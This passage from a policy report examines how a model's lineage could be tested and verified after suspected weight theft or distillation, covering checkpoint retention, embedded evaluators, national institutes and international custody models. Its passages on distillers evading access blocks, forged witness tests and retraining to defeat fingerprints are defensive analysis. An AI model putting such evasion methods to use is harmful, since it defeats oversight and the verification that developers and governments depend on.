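A dispute may concern a version of the model that C stopped using years ago or never released. Developers save many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training, and a thief can take whichever one is on the servers at the time. Outsiders already work with some checkpoints, as OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early ones since the launch of GPT-4.

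Developers mostly decide how long to keep checkpoints. Anthropic pledged in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That is more than a lineage test of a released model needs, but the pledge doesn't cover a checkpoint stolen halfway through training, or any period after the company closes.

C could lose a checkpoint by accident, during a storage clean-up or a move to new machines, or it could falsely claim to have lost one. A hash stored elsewhere would reveal changes to a checkpoint but would not help if the checkpoint were missing.

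Storage costs don't justify discarding old checkpoints. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing the 4 terabytes of a two-trillion-parameter model costs $1,200 a year, and storing a hundred such checkpoints costs $120,000 a year. Security is a better objection, since every old checkpoint on a working server is another model that could be stolen. C can address this risk by moving old checkpoints to encrypted offline disks.

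### Outside staff within the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These arrangements are for assessing model risks, and none mentions lineage testing. But someone with similar access could watch C run a lineage test while the weights stay where they are.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They work apart from the rest of METR so that confidential information doesn't spread. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Its other evaluators have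 less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says the same of its own agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

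The four OpenAI agreements differ a good deal. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can sample checkpoints from it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's announcement give more detail about what the evaluators can see and publish.

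| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk team, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records of past runs; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
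| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within agreed categories and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports; nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | A public report, with no results on internal-only models; a board committee gets the full version |
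| What the evaluator can say about the limits | What access it had, and whether it thinks redactions were justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

### Whether they could witness a lineage test

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous of the three, but all the material they exclude could matter in a lineage test. A witness who checks a comparison of weights will see the number and size of the model's layers, which are part of its architecture. Customer records could show whether the operator in B was distilling C's model or relaying questions to it. C's lawyers would probably run any investigation of a suspected theft, so much of what they found could be legally privileged.

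春夏冬 reports that Anthropic withholds architecture details from evaluators because they also work with other companies and because architecture seldom matters for assessing risk. If it does matter, staff can share it with internal approval. For a lineage test, C should give that approval in the contract, because otherwise it could refuse once it knew the test was going badly.

Restrictions on publication could do more harm. If someone stole an unreleased model from OpenAI, Transluce couldn't publish a match under its terms. Under Apollo Research's terms, an evaluator who heard from an engineer that a disk had gone missing couldn't publish this unless OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence proved it. The evaluator could at least report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

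A developer's right to redact can keep important evidence out of a published review. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic could even have vetoed an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it made no redactions. The two reviews aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one relied only on Anthropic's risk report, while the later one drew on much more confidential material.

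A lineage test needs less secrecy than a risk assessment. The witness can publish the similarity score, the comparison models' scores, the threshold and the number of runs without revealing how to build the model. The contract should list these items and exempt them from redaction. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for the public to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. Lineage methods are also new, so a witness who announced only "match" or "no match" would be asking the public for the same trust.

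Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent or large enough for its role. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The social ties matter less for a witness who follows a fixed procedure and publishes the numbers than for an assessor who must weigh ambiguous evidence. The power to revoke access matters at least as much, because C could end the arrangement when a test became inconvenient. A law could prevent that. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators and their independence.

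Even a well-placed witness could miss fraud in C's equipment. C could secretly forward the witness's questions to the service in B and present the replies as its own model's, so the two sets of answers would match almost perfectly. To prevent this, the witness should compute the hash of the weight file on a separate device, watch C load that file onto a machine with no network connection, and check some of the machine's answers against ones that C lodged before the dispute.

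### Minimum safeguards

Before the test, C and the witness should write a plan that names the suspected parent, the method and its version, the comparison models, the threshold and the number of runs. They should lodge a hash of the plan with someone else. C could still experiment on the suspect beforehand through an anonymous account, so the witness should draw new prompts after lodging the plan, if the method allows it, and someone other than C should choose the comparison models. Otherwise C could leave out an unrelated model that it knows to be close to the suspect. In the earlier example, adding one such model made a clear match disappear.

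C should have a legal duty to keep every version it has offered to customers, licensees or its own staff, as well as the last checkpoint from each stage of training. It also needs to keep the serving software and the chat format. The duty should last as long as the model is controlled, plus the period in which a government can still bring a case. If C closes down, the files should pass to a named successor rather than to whoever buys its disks.

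C should also have to publish negative results. If it tests hundreds of unrelated services, a few will probably match by chance, and readers who see only the matches cannot judge how much they mean. C could publish the negative results under code numbers to avoid casting suspicion on the companies it has cleared. If C registers each test before starting it, readers will also see which tests it did not finish, including any it dropped because they pointed to a leak.

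Finally, someone C doesn't employ or pay should repeat the test. For a black-box test, that person can query both services from separate accounts, provided that C's model is still on sale and the operator in B hasn't changed the suspect model. But reproducing a test may require a model's weights, according to Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as reported by EconoTimes. In that case, a second team would have to work at C's site and check the equipment from scratch. B would like to send its own expert, but under a control like the American letter of June 2026, C would need a licence before letting a foreigner see the weights.

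All these safeguards apply only once a test has begun. If C suspects that its weights have leaked, it can avoid the rules by never starting a test. A's law would therefore have to require C to report suspected thefts and let officials order a test that C doesn't want.

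## A national testing institute as custodian and tester

If A's law lets officials order a test that company C doesn't want, the natural candidate to run it is the government institute that already examines C's models for other dangers. The institute has no model of its own to sell, and it belongs to a state with long practice in keeping secrets, but that state also made the accusation.

### What the institutes do now

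The American institute is a small division of the Commerce Department. It recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it did nearly all its public work as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

CAISI can test models before and after release under new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026 by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots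 toward safety* (2026) reports that the older arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda of understanding, which courts usually don't enforce.

A developer can do all this without handing over any weights by running a version without safeguards on its own servers and letting the evaluators send it questions. There is no public record of CAISI or its British counterpart holding the weights of a closed model. Both can download open models, but that doesn't show they could keep a closed model's weights secure.

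In June 2026 a presidential order added another voluntary channel, through which developers may give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA) defines which models count, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Access is limited to 30 days before release to trusted partners, and the order rules out compulsory licensing, according to a law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month's access could be enough to compute a fingerprint, but it gives the government no right to keep a copy.

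The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology department, does similar work with about eight times CAISI's budget. The two sometimes test models together. In July they evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter by the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026).

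Europe has gone furthest in giving a testing body legal powers. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and since August 2026 the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The Office may do this only to check compliance with the Act or investigate a serious risk, so a lineage test for another country's export office would not qualify. Singapore instead placed its institute at Nanyang Technological University, separate from any enforcement agency.

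China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing universities and research bodies, some close to the state, rather than a single laboratory with its own testing staff. If A wanted a Chinese institute to check a result, it would first have to find out which member could run the test and who would be responsible for it.

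### What a national institute could offer

A legislature can give an institute powers that an outside evaluator working at C's offices lacks, because C would never grant them in a contract. The institute could inspect C's copy without notice, order C to deposit a fingerprint by a fixed date, and collect fingerprints from C's closest rivals for comparison. If the suspect model runs in a data centre inside A, a court could let the institute examine its weights there.

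A national institute that employs only A's citizens also avoids the problem of foreign staff, so it could keep and run a reference copy even under a control like the American letter of June 2026.

The institute's ability to keep the material secret is a more doubtful advantage. The state has guarded buildings and people with security clearances, but the institute may have neither. An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year. The full security team that RAND describes for SL4 could cost twice that. The cheapest solution would be to borrow a vault from an intelligence agency, but intelligence agencies are also the part of the government most likely to want the contents.

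CAISI could easily afford to keep fingerprints, so the case for a national institute is much stronger for a fingerprint registry than for a store of runnable copies.

### One department, several interests

The American testing institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. In June the department put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under those controls, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recounts. The institute had an agreement with Anthropic at the time. If someone had stolen either model during that period, the same department would have written the restriction, tested the suspected copy and decided on the penalty.

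Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who withdrew the June licence requirement, has also presented test results as a national victory. When CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, NIST published the results with his statement that "American AI dominates". His remark doesn't make the measurements wrong, and anyone can rerun many of the benchmarks on DeepSeek's open models. But nobody outside the institute could rerun a lineage test against a secret reference, so a similar remark about such a test would do more damage.

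Some of CAISI's technical work gives reason for confidence in it as a tester. In its preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, CAISI warned that the model's cyber capability score was less certain than other models' scores because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A tester in a lineage dispute should be equally open about a small comparison set. But CAISI has not publicly tested lineage. Its report on the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model covers capabilities, security and safeguards.

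CAISI's independence has weakened since then. The Associated Press reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two former officials said the government had asked CAISI's managers to report informally to a White House office. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next left after a few months. Some people quoted in the AP report think closeness to the White House could bring the institute more money and influence. But that closeness would also make a finding against a foreign company less believable, because the company could reasonably ask who saw the draft.

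### The advisory of September 2026

A recent accusation shows how a government presents such evidence when no rule requires it to explain how it reached its conclusions. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

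| Company and its models | Alleged period | American models allegedly used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, K3) | From mid-2025 | Claude, including Fable 5; Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax (M2) | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun (Step 4) | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 |
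| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 |

The published technical detail is mostly about access. The agencies describe resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from, premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks the first. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlights prompts that asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. According to ExecutiveGov, the advisory also lists signs that someone is distilling a developer's model, and maps the conduct to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

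This is useful to a developer's security team, but a sceptic can check little of it because the findings on individual companies come without account records, similarity scores or error rates. Some of the allegations also began with the developers. Anthropic had accused three of the six companies in February, and according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. A government that relies on the developers' records also inherits their conflicts of interest.

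At least one entry is hard to follow. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But according to Digital Today, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so its answers can't have gone into the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models. To run a lineage test, they would have had to say which version, because the tester has to name one suspect model and one parent model.

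The accusation against Moonshot is also partly about dates. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, made it in July. In Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replies that Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have needed to build a leading model in 15 days. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because Fable was already on sale when the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, and 1 July is the day after the restriction ended. A developer can also add another model's answers late in training, without starting again. None of this shows that Moonshot did so, and Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of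 evidence.

CAISI was in a good position to compare Kimi K3 with an Anthropic model. It tested Kimi K3 in July and had an agreement with Anthropic, so it might have arranged access to both. No such comparison is public.

#### The replies

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* also reports no immediate response. The Chinese government replied within a day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said she had not read the reports but called on the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

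In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The American research centre CSET points out, in the introduction to its translation *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, that the ministry had also combined denial and justification in July.

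A lineage test could settle some of the facts, but not whether distillation is acceptable, which is most of what the ministry disputes. Published scores with a stated method would at least have given Moonshot's engineers something more specific to answer than a list of model names. Researchers could test the ministry's claim the same way, and more easily, since many of the Chinese models are open.

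#### Deliberately altered answers

The agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers for customers they suspect of distillation, which would complicate any later test. A student model would have learned from answers that C's model doesn't normally give, so a test using a reference made from normal answers could miss the connection. C should deposit a record of each alteration and the dates it was used. A consistent alteration might serve as a planted mark, though a developer would have to check that student models learn it.

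The practice also makes black-box tests harder to repeat. An expert from B who sends thousands of unusual questions to C's public service will look much like a distiller. If C's software alters the replies, the expert may find no match where the institute found one, and neither would know why. The institute should therefore give such experts an account for which C has turned off the alterations, and check that they are off.

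### When the government wants the model for itself

Developers have their own reasons to distrust a state custodian. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying that it would not be misplaced to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". An intelligence service with this view will take an interest in the custodian's reference copies, especially if they have no safeguards.

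The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how sharply a developer and its own government can disagree. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

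The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. C would have no such influence over a deposited reference copy, because it couldn't update, restrict or switch off the copy. The copy would therefore suit a defence ministry better than the service C sells. If the ministry has already refused limits on a model it pays for, C will wonder how long it would respect limits on a copy held in a government building.

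This danger has practical limits. A reference copy goes out of date, often within months, and a military that wants to use a model every day needs servers, support and updates. A government could also try to seize the weights from C directly. But a seizure would probably lead to a public court fight, whereas officials could use a copy they already held without C finding out.

The dispute may also make C less willing to help. A company in litigation with its government may fear that whatever it tells the institute will reach the government's lawyers. It might deposit the minimum, answer slowly, or keep quiet about a suspected theft. Foreign developers have even less reason to cooperate. The operator in B would hardly send its weights to an institute in A to clear its name, and B's other developers wouldn't send fingerprints of their models for comparison. The institute's comparison set would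 then lack the unrelated models most like the suspect, making a false match more likely.

### Banning other uses of the copy

The most direct remedy is a law that lets the institute use a deposited copy only for lineage tests. It should explicitly forbid the tempting exceptions: intelligence, military use, improving the government's own models, and helping another company. It should also cover anything made from the copy, because otherwise an agency could distil the model and truthfully say that the original never left the vault. C needs the right to sue and to see the access log, and staff who break the rule should face prosecution.

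Such laws can work for long periods and then fail in an emergency, which is when C's model would be most valuable to the government. American law had long required the Census Bureau, then as now part of the Commerce Department, to keep individual answers confidential. In 1942 Congress suspended that protection for the duration of the war. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found documents showing that in 1943 the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

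A ban is therefore more convincing if breaking it also requires the cooperation of someone outside the executive. Suppose the institute encrypts the copy so that opening it takes two shares of the key, one held by the institute and one by a court. A defence ministry would then have to persuade a judge as well as the institute's head. Giving the second share to C would protect C better but would also let it block a test it didn't want. Neither arrangement prevents misuse by the people in the room once the copy is running, so C should be allowed an observer.

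A fingerprint needs far fewer of these arrangements. No ministry can use a refusal vector for military purposes, so C risks little by depositing one, even with a government it is suing.

### Separating the institute from enforcement

The second remedy is to move the institute out of the department that enforces the control. In the invented case, A's export office would send a written request naming the suspect and the suspected parent. The institute would choose the method, run the test and publish the scores, and the export office would have no say in any of it. The institute would also publish how many requests it received and how many ended without a match.

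Even if the institute were moved, its head would need a fixed term, so that a minister couldn't dismiss them over an unwelcome result, and its budget would have to run for several years. Political influence can be informal, as in CAISI's reported arrangement with the White House, which no organisation chart would have shown. The right to publish matters at least as much. In his August letter, Khanna complained that CAISI's results no longer appeared, and under its rules nobody could make CAISI release them. The institute would also need to publish tests that found no match, because otherwise it would look like an accuser even if every match it reported were correct.

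The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either produce their own safety evaluations or choose who does them. That body, rather than C or the export office, could also choose the laboratory for a lineage test.

A drawback of separation is that the institute will not hear what intelligence officers may know, for example that a particular disk left C's building. This helps the test, though, because an analyst who knows about the disk will find it harder to accept a score below the threshold. The decision-maker can combine the test result with the intelligence afterwards. The institute does need a few facts that affect the comparison, such as C's chat format, and it should record who supplied them.

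Separation does little to reassure B, however, because an independent agency in A still depends on A's parliament for its money, and its staff are still A's citizens.

### Having other countries' institutes accept the result

Under mutual recognition, the institutes of several countries would agree on a method and accept one another's findings, much as countries accept one another's laboratory certificates in trade. They could build on some existing practice in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China.

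The network has run several joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Small differences in their methods and settings affected the results considerably. In the second, led by Singapore, the members tested two open models in ten languages. The third, in 2025, examined leaks of sensitive data, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents. None of the three concerned lineage. The first two used models that anyone could download, so they don't show that the institutes could share a secret reference.

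The result of the first exercise is a warning for lineage testing, which is at least as sensitive to settings. Before recognising one another's findings, the institutes would have to fix the prompts, settings, comparison models and threshold. Each would then have to pass a trial on models whose ancestry the organiser knows and the institute doesn't. If an institute's true false-match rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no mistake on *n* unrelated models is

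(1 − *p*)^*n*

If an institute's false-match rate *p* were 5%, its chance of testing 59 unrelated models without a false match would be just under one in twenty. An institute that does so has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 models without a false match. Institutes could feasibly test that many open models, but they would learn less about the closed models that the real disputes will concern.

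Agreement between institutes protects better against cheating than against a bad method. Suppose each institute has a 1% chance of falsely matching an innocent suspect model. If their errors were independent, both would do so only 0.01% of the time. But if 0.8 percentage points of that 1% come from something they share, such as a comparison set without the suspect model's closest relatives, both will make the same mistake about 0.8% of the time, and the second test adds little. At least one institute should therefore use a different method and choose its own comparison models.

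The institutes wouldn't all need a copy of C's model. C's home institute could send the others a weight-derived fingerprint, or let their staff watch the test, subject to whatever licence A's law requires for foreigners. That would catch an institute that invented its scores, but it would catch one that computed the fingerprint from the wrong model only if the visitors also checked the file against a hash lodged before the dispute.

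Recognition by A's allies would help A persuade its own courts and trading partners, but the company in B would see only its accuser's friends agreeing with each other. B's government would have reason to accept the arrangement only if an institute it trusted took part and A accepted that institute's findings against A's own companies. Such a bargain could benefit both sides. China's commerce ministry already accuses American companies of distilling Chinese models, and if it adopts its draft export list, some Chinese models will be controlled too. American developers could then be suspected, with the reference held in Beijing.

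## An international body as custodian and tester

A and B might both accept an organisation in which each has a vote and neither is in charge. No such organisation tests AI models yet, but three international bodies already help rival states check one another in fields that involve dangerous material: the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the World Health Organization (WHO), which inspects the last known stocks of smallpox virus. Their experience is evidence about how states can share custody and testing, but not about whether lineage tests work.

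### Chemical weapons: a shared library of spectra

The OPCW checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. One way to identify a chemical is to break its molecules into charged fragments and record how many there are of each mass. The resulting pattern, called a mass spectrum, works much like a fingerprint. The OPCW keeps reference spectra in its Central Analytical Database and compares samples with them.

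The OPCW shares this database with its members. It released a new version in January and offered copies on DVD, on a memory stick or by download (OPCW, 2026).

The strict rules govern which spectra are accepted. Under the OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024), a laboratory that contributes a spectrum must also describe its instrument and settings. At least three specialists in the technique must approve the spectrum in writing and resolve any differences between them. Their group then proposes it to the Director-General, who asks the Executive Council, a committee of member states, to approve it.

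A fingerprint registry could copy one of these rules. With some kinds of spectrum, the laboratory must also submit the spectrum of a common chemical, such as tributyl phosphate, recorded under the same conditions, so that other laboratories can tell whether an odd result comes from the substance or the instrument. Company C could run a well-known open model on its own servers, with the same software and settings it uses for its own model, and deposit both sets of answers. If a tester later gets different answers from the open model, the two setups differ, and a comparison with C's model would be unreliable.

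The OPCW relies on national laboratories for much of its testing. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors analyse samples on site where they can. If they send samples away, at least two designated laboratories chosen by the Director-General must analyse them. According to an OPCW guide, the team divides each sample into eight portions. It uses two on site, reserves five for outside laboratories, and leaves one with the inspected state, which can therefore repeat the analysis itself. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* adds that the organisation doesn't disclose which laboratories worked on which case, so a government that wants to pressure one must first find out which it is.

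OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan. Many belong to armed forces or defence ministries, so they are hardly independent of their governments. Each must have outside accreditation and must normally take a proficiency test every year, with at least two As and a B on its last three tests.

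Laboratories sometimes fail, and four of the 29 were under temporary suspension in March 2026. A suspended laboratory receives no real samples. Judging by the grades, the four are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. National laboratories also help run the tests. In one recent round, the OPCW (2025) had a British laboratory prepare the samples and a Brazilian one evaluate the results.

A similar network for lineage tests could include institutes from both A and B. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 of 25 qualified laboratories would shade a result in A's favour. If the Director-General picked two at random, the chance that both lean towards A would be

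(5/25) × (4/24) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3%. So if a finding against B needs two laboratories to agree, A can seldom manufacture one. But if five other laboratories lean towards B, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 37%, and that one could block a true match. The body would need a rule for disagreements, such as sending the material to a third laboratory.

### Nuclear traces: samples without names

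The IAEA looks for signs of undeclared nuclear work by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* describes instruments that can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. Before analysis, the agency relabels the samples to hide the country and site they came from. It also adds control samples, whose contents it knows, without telling the laboratories which they are. Even the agency's own laboratory works from anonymous bar-coded containers, according to an IAEA description of its services.

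That laboratory analyses nearly all the nuclear material samples but can handle no more than 20% of the environmental samples, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*. National laboratories analyse the rest. In August 2025 the IAEA counted 26 qualified laboratories in its network, from thirteen states and the European Commission. Some member states also supply the reference materials that laboratories use to check their measurements.

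Analysts at the agency then compare the results with the state's declaration of its nuclear material, according to an IAEA guide. The operator in B could make a comparable declaration by handing over dated checkpoints from the start of its training run. A tester could check whether the early checkpoints plausibly lead to the finished model, and would need nothing from C to do so.

Coding would help in lineage tests too. Suppose the international body sends C's fingerprint to a laboratory, along with ten numbered files of answers, only one of which came from the suspect model. A laboratory that wants to please A has to guess which file to report as a match. It will guess correctly one time in ten, and two laboratories working separately will both guess correctly one time in a hundred.

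If the nine decoys come from open models, the laboratory can identify them from a public catalogue and find the suspect's file by elimination. The body should therefore use models it has privately retrained. It should also either remove anything that identifies the suspect, such as the model's name in an answer, or send only the first token of each reply.

The IAEA can test only what it has access to. The Director General of the IAEA (2026) told its board in June that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran in February. An AI body with a right to examine weights in B's data centres could lose its access just as suddenly. It could still query a public service, at least until the operator blocked its accounts.

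### Smallpox: two national holders under inspection

WHO oversees the smallpox virus but holds none of it. The only two authorised stocks are at the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. National staff keep the virus and do the research, and WHO sends independent experts to inspect each site. A 2007 resolution of WHO's member states calls for inspections every two years and for the reports to be published after redaction for scientific and security reasons.

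The inspections have fallen behind schedule. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists fifteen visits since 2009 but none to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap that includes the Covid-19 pandemic. WHO also cannot make either country give up its stock. A WHO report records that the member states agreed to discuss destroying the virus in 2019, and both stocks still exist.

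The arrangement has nevertheless survived a serious political break. The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026. One reason given in CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) was WHO's failure to show that it was independent of its members' political influence. Three months later, WHO's inspectors spent a week at the Atlanta laboratory. According to the WHO (2026) summary of their report, the laboratory had sustained its compliance with international standards and had no problems requiring immediate correction, though the inspectors asked for a follow-up plan. The visit probably went ahead because both sides found it useful, which provides some guarantee, though a weaker one than a treaty.

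WHO schedules its visits after each laboratory's annual shutdown and decontamination, according to its report on the 2017 inspection in Atlanta. The inspectors can then enter rooms that are hard to reach while people are handling live virus. Inspectors could likewise visit a model vault when the reference copy is encrypted and the test machines are empty. Foreign experts could then examine the locks, logs and network without access to readable weights, so they might not need an export licence.

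Planned visits to declared sites don't reveal undeclared stocks. In *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*, Grens describes how a researcher clearing out a storage unit on the National Institutes of Health campus in 2014 found several decades-old vials of smallpox that nobody had been looking for.

### How far the comparison holds

None of these bodies stockpiles the dangerous material it oversees. The OPCW shares spectra, the IAEA handles small samples, and the WHO inspects stocks held by two governments. The IAEA does own a reserve of uranium in Kazakhstan, but it is fuel for power reactors and would need much further enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. On this evidence, an AI body should hold fingerprints and supervise copies held by others, if the reasons behind these arrangements also apply to models.

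The most important distinction, between reference data and the controlled item itself, applies even more strongly to AI models. Nobody can turn a reference spectrum back into a nerve agent, so the OPCW can share its database with every member. Nobody can rebuild a model from a refusal vector either. But a reference copy is the controlled item, and a thief can copy it perfectly without removing anything. A careful count will reveal that a canister or vial has been stolen, but counting disks won't reveal that a model has been copied. Inspectors of a model vault therefore have to establish whether anyone could have made a copy, which is much harder than establishing whether anything is missing.

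Fingerprints are easier to evade than spectra. An operator who knows C's secret questions can retrain the suspect model to answer them differently, whereas a chemist can't change sarin's spectrum without making a different substance. An AI body could share some weight-derived fingerprints with its members, but it would have to keep the questions secret even from them.

Checking a new entry is also harder for models than for chemicals. Any competent laboratory with a pure sample can remeasure a spectrum, so specialists from several countries can judge whether it is right. But only someone with access to C's weights can recompute C's fingerprint. An international body would therefore have to send a witness to C when C makes the fingerprint, or rely on a national institute that sent one.

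Controlling the original stock also matters less if people can recreate the item. In 2015 WHO convened two groups of experts on the use of synthetic biology to recreate smallpox virus. Similarly, people can use distillation or independent training to reproduce much of what C's model does without any of its weights. An international body cannot prevent either by guarding the weights.

Smallpox research also suggests an option between depositing a full copy and depositing a fingerprint. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that a WHO committee had proposed letting outside laboratories work with fragments of up to 20% of the virus's genome. C could similarly deposit one layer of its model. One layer of a 4-terabyte model with 100 equal layers would take up 40 gigabytes, and nobody could run the model from it. A tester could compare that layer directly with the suspect's weights.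 The comparison might also expose a shuffle of the internal coordinates, because an operator has to shuffle them the same way throughout the network. However, the deposited layer would reveal part of C's architecture, and nobody appears to have tested how well one layer identifies a disguised derivative.

### What the proposals for an AI agency cover

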